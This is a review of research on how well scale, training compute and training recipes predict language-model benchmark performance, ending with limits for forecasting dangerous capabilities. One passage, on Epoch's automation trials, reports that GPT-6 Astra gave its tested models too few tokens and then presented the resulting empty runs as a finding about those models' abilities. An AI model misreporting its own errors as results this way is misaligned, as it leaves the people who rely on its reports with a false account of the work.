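In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained sparse and dense models on about 65 billion tokens. A sparse model did about as well as a dense model with the same total number of parameters on questions about world knowledge, but worse on common sense and mathematics. This comparison favors dense models, because a dense model takes more compute to train than a sparse model with the same total number of parameters.

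Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, instead held training compute fixed and found that sparser models reached a lower loss on text. On tests of knowledge, common sense and language understanding, a model's errors depended on its loss and not on its sparsity, so the sparser models also did better on these tests. On reading comprehension, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. The researchers suspect this is because sparser models do less computation per token when answering, but they did not establish the cause.

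Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) compared knowledge and reasoning most directly in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on 125 billion tokens and compared models that used the same number of parameters per token, and therefore about the same training compute. More sparsity consistently improved results on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on HellaSwag. On mathematics problems, it helped only when training compute was small. With more compute, denser models did better, even though the sparser ones had a lower training loss. The same reversal occurred on programming tests.

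Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and taking the most common of 128 answers both raised the scores, but neither removed the disadvantage of very sparse models.

A shortage of training data may explain much of the reversal. Mathematics performance peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the experts. With 125 billion tokens, a model reaches that ratio at about 6 billion total parameters, and adding experts lowers the ratio. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more training data could make sparser models the better choice for reasoning too.

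Sparse models still do well on evaluations that cover many abilities. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) evaluated models on 14 benchmarks and found that sparse ones could outperform dense ones that used three times as many parameters per token.

In Ruan and colleagues' terms, a sparse family may gain knowledge more efficiently than reasoning ability. Their original data aren't enough to test this, because Mixtral was the only sparse family among the 21 and they had no figure for its training compute.

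## 2025 to 2026: how much scale alone predicts

Two model families can follow the same curve but need very different amounts of compute to reach the same point on it. Outsiders often know a new model's size but little about how it was made. Two statistical studies estimated how much they can still predict about its performance, using many more models than the BIG-bench collaboration had.

### Adding the recipe to the prediction

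In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded how developers built 92 open models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each of 12 benchmarks, they trained two predictors. One used only the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other could also use the make-up of the training text and details of the architecture. Both used decision trees, which group models by their features and predict a score for each group.

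Many developers don't publish the make-up of their training text, so Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts with no prompt and used a classifier to sort them into web pages, code, books and other types. Where they could check the method against the real training data, it worked well for the broad types, with a correlation of 0.92 for web text.

Using more information about the recipe reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by about 3% to 28%. The table gives some of the average errors, in percentage points, for models that were not used to train the predictor. The first column shows the error from always guessing the median score.

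| Benchmark | Median guess | Parameters and tokens | With data and architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions), five examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Lambada gained the most, and MathQA, a mathematics test, gained the least. The percentages describe the error that remained after the predictor had used scale, so they can understate what scale contributes. On MMLU, parameters and tokens removed 8.3 points of error, and everything else removed another 0.4. On Lambada, parameters and tokens removed 7.4 points, and everything else removed another 2.7.

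The share of code in the training text was the most important feature apart from scale. Models with more than about 20 to 25% code tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on language tests. Models trained on a high share of web text tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Architectural choices unrelated to size, such as how a model represents word order, had small effects. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which changing the training text mattered more than replacing the Transformer.

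Such correlations could have other causes, since developers who use more code differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues therefore trained several 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures. The results mostly matched the predictions. About 8% code was best for language alone, and 15 to 25% was a good compromise between language and programming. The web-text result was less clear, because a model trained on 50% web text had a slightly lower loss on TruthfulQA than one trained on 30%.

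The study excluded sparse models, so it can't show whether the same features would predict the results of a family like sparse BIG-G. Decision trees also can't extrapolate a trend beyond the model sizes in their data, and extrapolation of this kind failed for the largest PaLM model on BIG-bench.

### Training compute across 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a simpler equation that can be extended to larger models. They gathered 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then fitted this regression:

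ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and C is the training compute, calculated as 6ND. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and can rise or fall without limit. The constant β₀ sets the starting level. The term δ depends on which of three periods the model came out in, and ν depends on its developer. The term ε is the part of an individual model's result that the other terms don't explain.

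The estimate of β was 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. That raises a score of 10% to about 20%, 50% to about 69%, and 90% to about 95%.

Mertens and colleagues then divided the variation in log-odds among the terms. Compute accounted for 32%, the developer for 14% and the release period for about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from major developers, compute's share rose to 45%.

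Part of the 47% comes from differences between variants of the same base model, not from how efficiently companies train models from scratch. Most of the 809 models are variants made by further training an existing model, and 770 of them go back to only 211 base models. Variants of one base model have nearly the same training compute, so compute can't explain the differences between them.

The other terms can also be expressed as compute. An effect of size e on the log-odds is worth as much as multiplying compute by

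M = 10^(e / β)

The effect for the latest period was 0.69, which means a developer in late 2022 or 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 or early 2025 to get the same score. The effect for the middle period was almost the same, 0.70, so by this estimate nearly all the shared progress had happened by mid-2024.

Developers differed more in how much they got from their compute. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too imprecise to distinguish from no advantage. Some of Microsoft's lead may come from its Phi models, whose compute figures omit the compute used to generate their synthetic text.

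Even after the adjustment for developer and period, among the major developers' models, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. The base-10 logarithm of 41 is 1.61, and multiplying it by 0.79 gives 1.27 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise a score from 50% to about 78%. Such a gap in efficiency can therefore outweigh a tenfold difference in training compute.

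### Why compute matters more at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This figure measures something different from the 32%, which is a share of the variation among all the models, many of which have similar compute. For the frontier figure, the researchers took the best model from the first period and the best from the last, and broke down each model's score into the terms of the regression. Compute made up 77% of the total for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

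Between those two models, training compute grew about 5,000-fold, from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 operations. That is 3.7 factors of ten, each worth 0.79, or 2.9 in all. The growth far exceeds both the 7.5-fold effect of shared progress and the largest advantage of any developer, about 60-fold. The researchers made the same calculation for the smallest models from major developers that score at least 15%, where the earlier model is Google's Flan-UL2 and the later one Nvidia's Minitron 4B:

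| Source of the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The score rose from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B to 84.6% for GPT-4.5, and the growth in compute would have been enough to explain the whole gain. In the second comparison, the score barely rose, from 16.6% to 18.0%, but the newer model, Nvidia's Minitron, took only a fiftieth of the compute to train. This figure somewhat overstates the saving, because Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model, and it appears to leave out the compute used to train that larger model.

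The frontier result also depends on using one value of β for every model. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the 61 larger models from major developers separately, β fell to 0.47. With that value, increasing compute by 3.7 factors of ten predicts a gain of only 1.7, about two thirds of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Compute would still be the largest single cause, but improvements in method would have to account for the rest.

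The figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is an outside estimate. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on such estimates, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

The gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold on the hardest problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. The researchers suspect that some developers aimed their training at mathematics. Forecasts based only on compute are therefore likely to have larger errors on a narrow skill than on a broad exam.

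### Can anyone predict a single task?

Researchers disagree about how regularly performance on a single task changes with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie et al., 2025) reanalyzed existing data on this relationship and found a close linear fit in only 39% of cases. In the others, performance could jump, fluctuate or get worse as scale increased. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend.

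Krajewski and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained their own models with a fixed recipe and a fixed number of tokens per parameter, and found that a simple law described accuracy on several popular tests:

−ln(accuracy) ≈ A / C^α

A and α are constants for the task. If accuracy is 50% and α is 0.3, the left side is 0.69. Ten times as much compute halves it to 0.35, which means an accuracy of 71%. Another factor of ten raises accuracy to 84%.

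These findings are compatible, because Lourie and colleagues looked at experiments with different set-ups, where a change in data or testing can move a model off the line, while Krajewski and colleagues removed most such differences before fitting their curve. A linear fit is also a strict test, since a task on which accuracy follows an S-curve may be quite predictable and still fail it. But a law that holds within one recipe is little help in judging a competitor's model, whose A and α may differ.

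A third approach drops the fixed formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on the histories of many public models to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy earlier in training and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-curve. The network also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

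The family may still matter despite that last result, because the network is given the new model's early results, which already reflect its data and architecture. That is much more information than planned compute alone provides. Ruan and colleagues' shared capability measures have the same advantage, since they are also based on a model's own test scores.

The method is therefore most useful to a developer partway through a training run. Before the run begins, the developer can rely on a law like the one from Krajewski and colleagues if the recipe stays the same. Outsiders who know neither the recipe nor any results have to accept errors about as large as those Mertens and colleagues found.

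### Two current models with similar overall scores

Even an accurate forecast of overall performance would leave some large differences unexplained. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

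The percentages come from a list of requirements that Epoch also applies to its employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a model needs 100% before Epoch can safely leave a task to it, so none of the six met the standard. The paper also describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra, an older OpenAI model, met most of the requirements but made a serious mistake in a pilot experiment. It allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

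GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 65% in that earlier round. The round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the later round was about as small and weighted its tasks equally, one model could gain a 17-point lead by fully solving two tasks that the other failed completely.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found the opposite order for the two newer models in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity, though they considered it poor at software engineering. Epoch's tasks therefore don't show that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general.

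The older pair also differed by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on the software engineering version of the index. The overall difference is too small to mean much, because Mantell and Stewart list Fable 5.1 at 166.

None of these comparisons measures the effect of scale, because nobody matched the models' training compute. Fable 5.2 may have done better on Epoch's tasks because Anthropic used more compute, chose different training data, or trained the model differently for long tasks. The comparison shows that two models with about the same overall score can differ considerably on a particular set of tasks. A formula that predicted the index perfectly from compute would have given both models about the same forecast and missed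 their difference on those tasks.

Training compute may be a less complete measure for recent models than it was for GPT-3 and BIG-G. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, using compute that 6ND doesn't count. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models for this reason. When they included those models, training compute accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor.

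### Dangerous capabilities

Safety researchers often need to know about one specific ability, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. A forecast that a new model will be only slightly better than the last one on average doesn't show that it will be only slightly better at that ability.

Liu and colleagues found that models trained on more code scored higher on programming and lower on language. A developer who raised the share of code could therefore leave a model's average score nearly unchanged while making it considerably better at programming, and perhaps at finding security flaws. Epoch AI similarly warns that a highly specialized model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its field.

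A low average error is not enough either. If Hu and colleagues' predictor were off by one point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on the last, its mean error would still be about 2%. Their results may not contain such a large miss, but the average alone can't rule it out. Safety depends on the error on the dangerous task, where an underestimate is worse than an overestimate.

Ordinary benchmarks may not include the relevant work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that how hard a task seems to a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be for AI. In Epoch's tests in February 2026, Claude could build a working, if inaccurate, web interface for a complex economic model but struggled to copy an article from one website to another. Such uneven abilities can make a model more or less dangerous than its average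 performance suggests.

Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test first. A model trained with a hundred times more compute than any before it, using similar methods, will very probably have abilities that its predecessors lacked, and its developer should plan tests before training ends. A small training run is weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities. On MMLU-Pro, the compute that major developers needed for a modest score fell 50-fold in about two years, so a limit based on compute alone would gradually miss models as capable as those it once caught. Developers therefore also need to test smaller models for dangerous abilities, especially after training them on specialized data.
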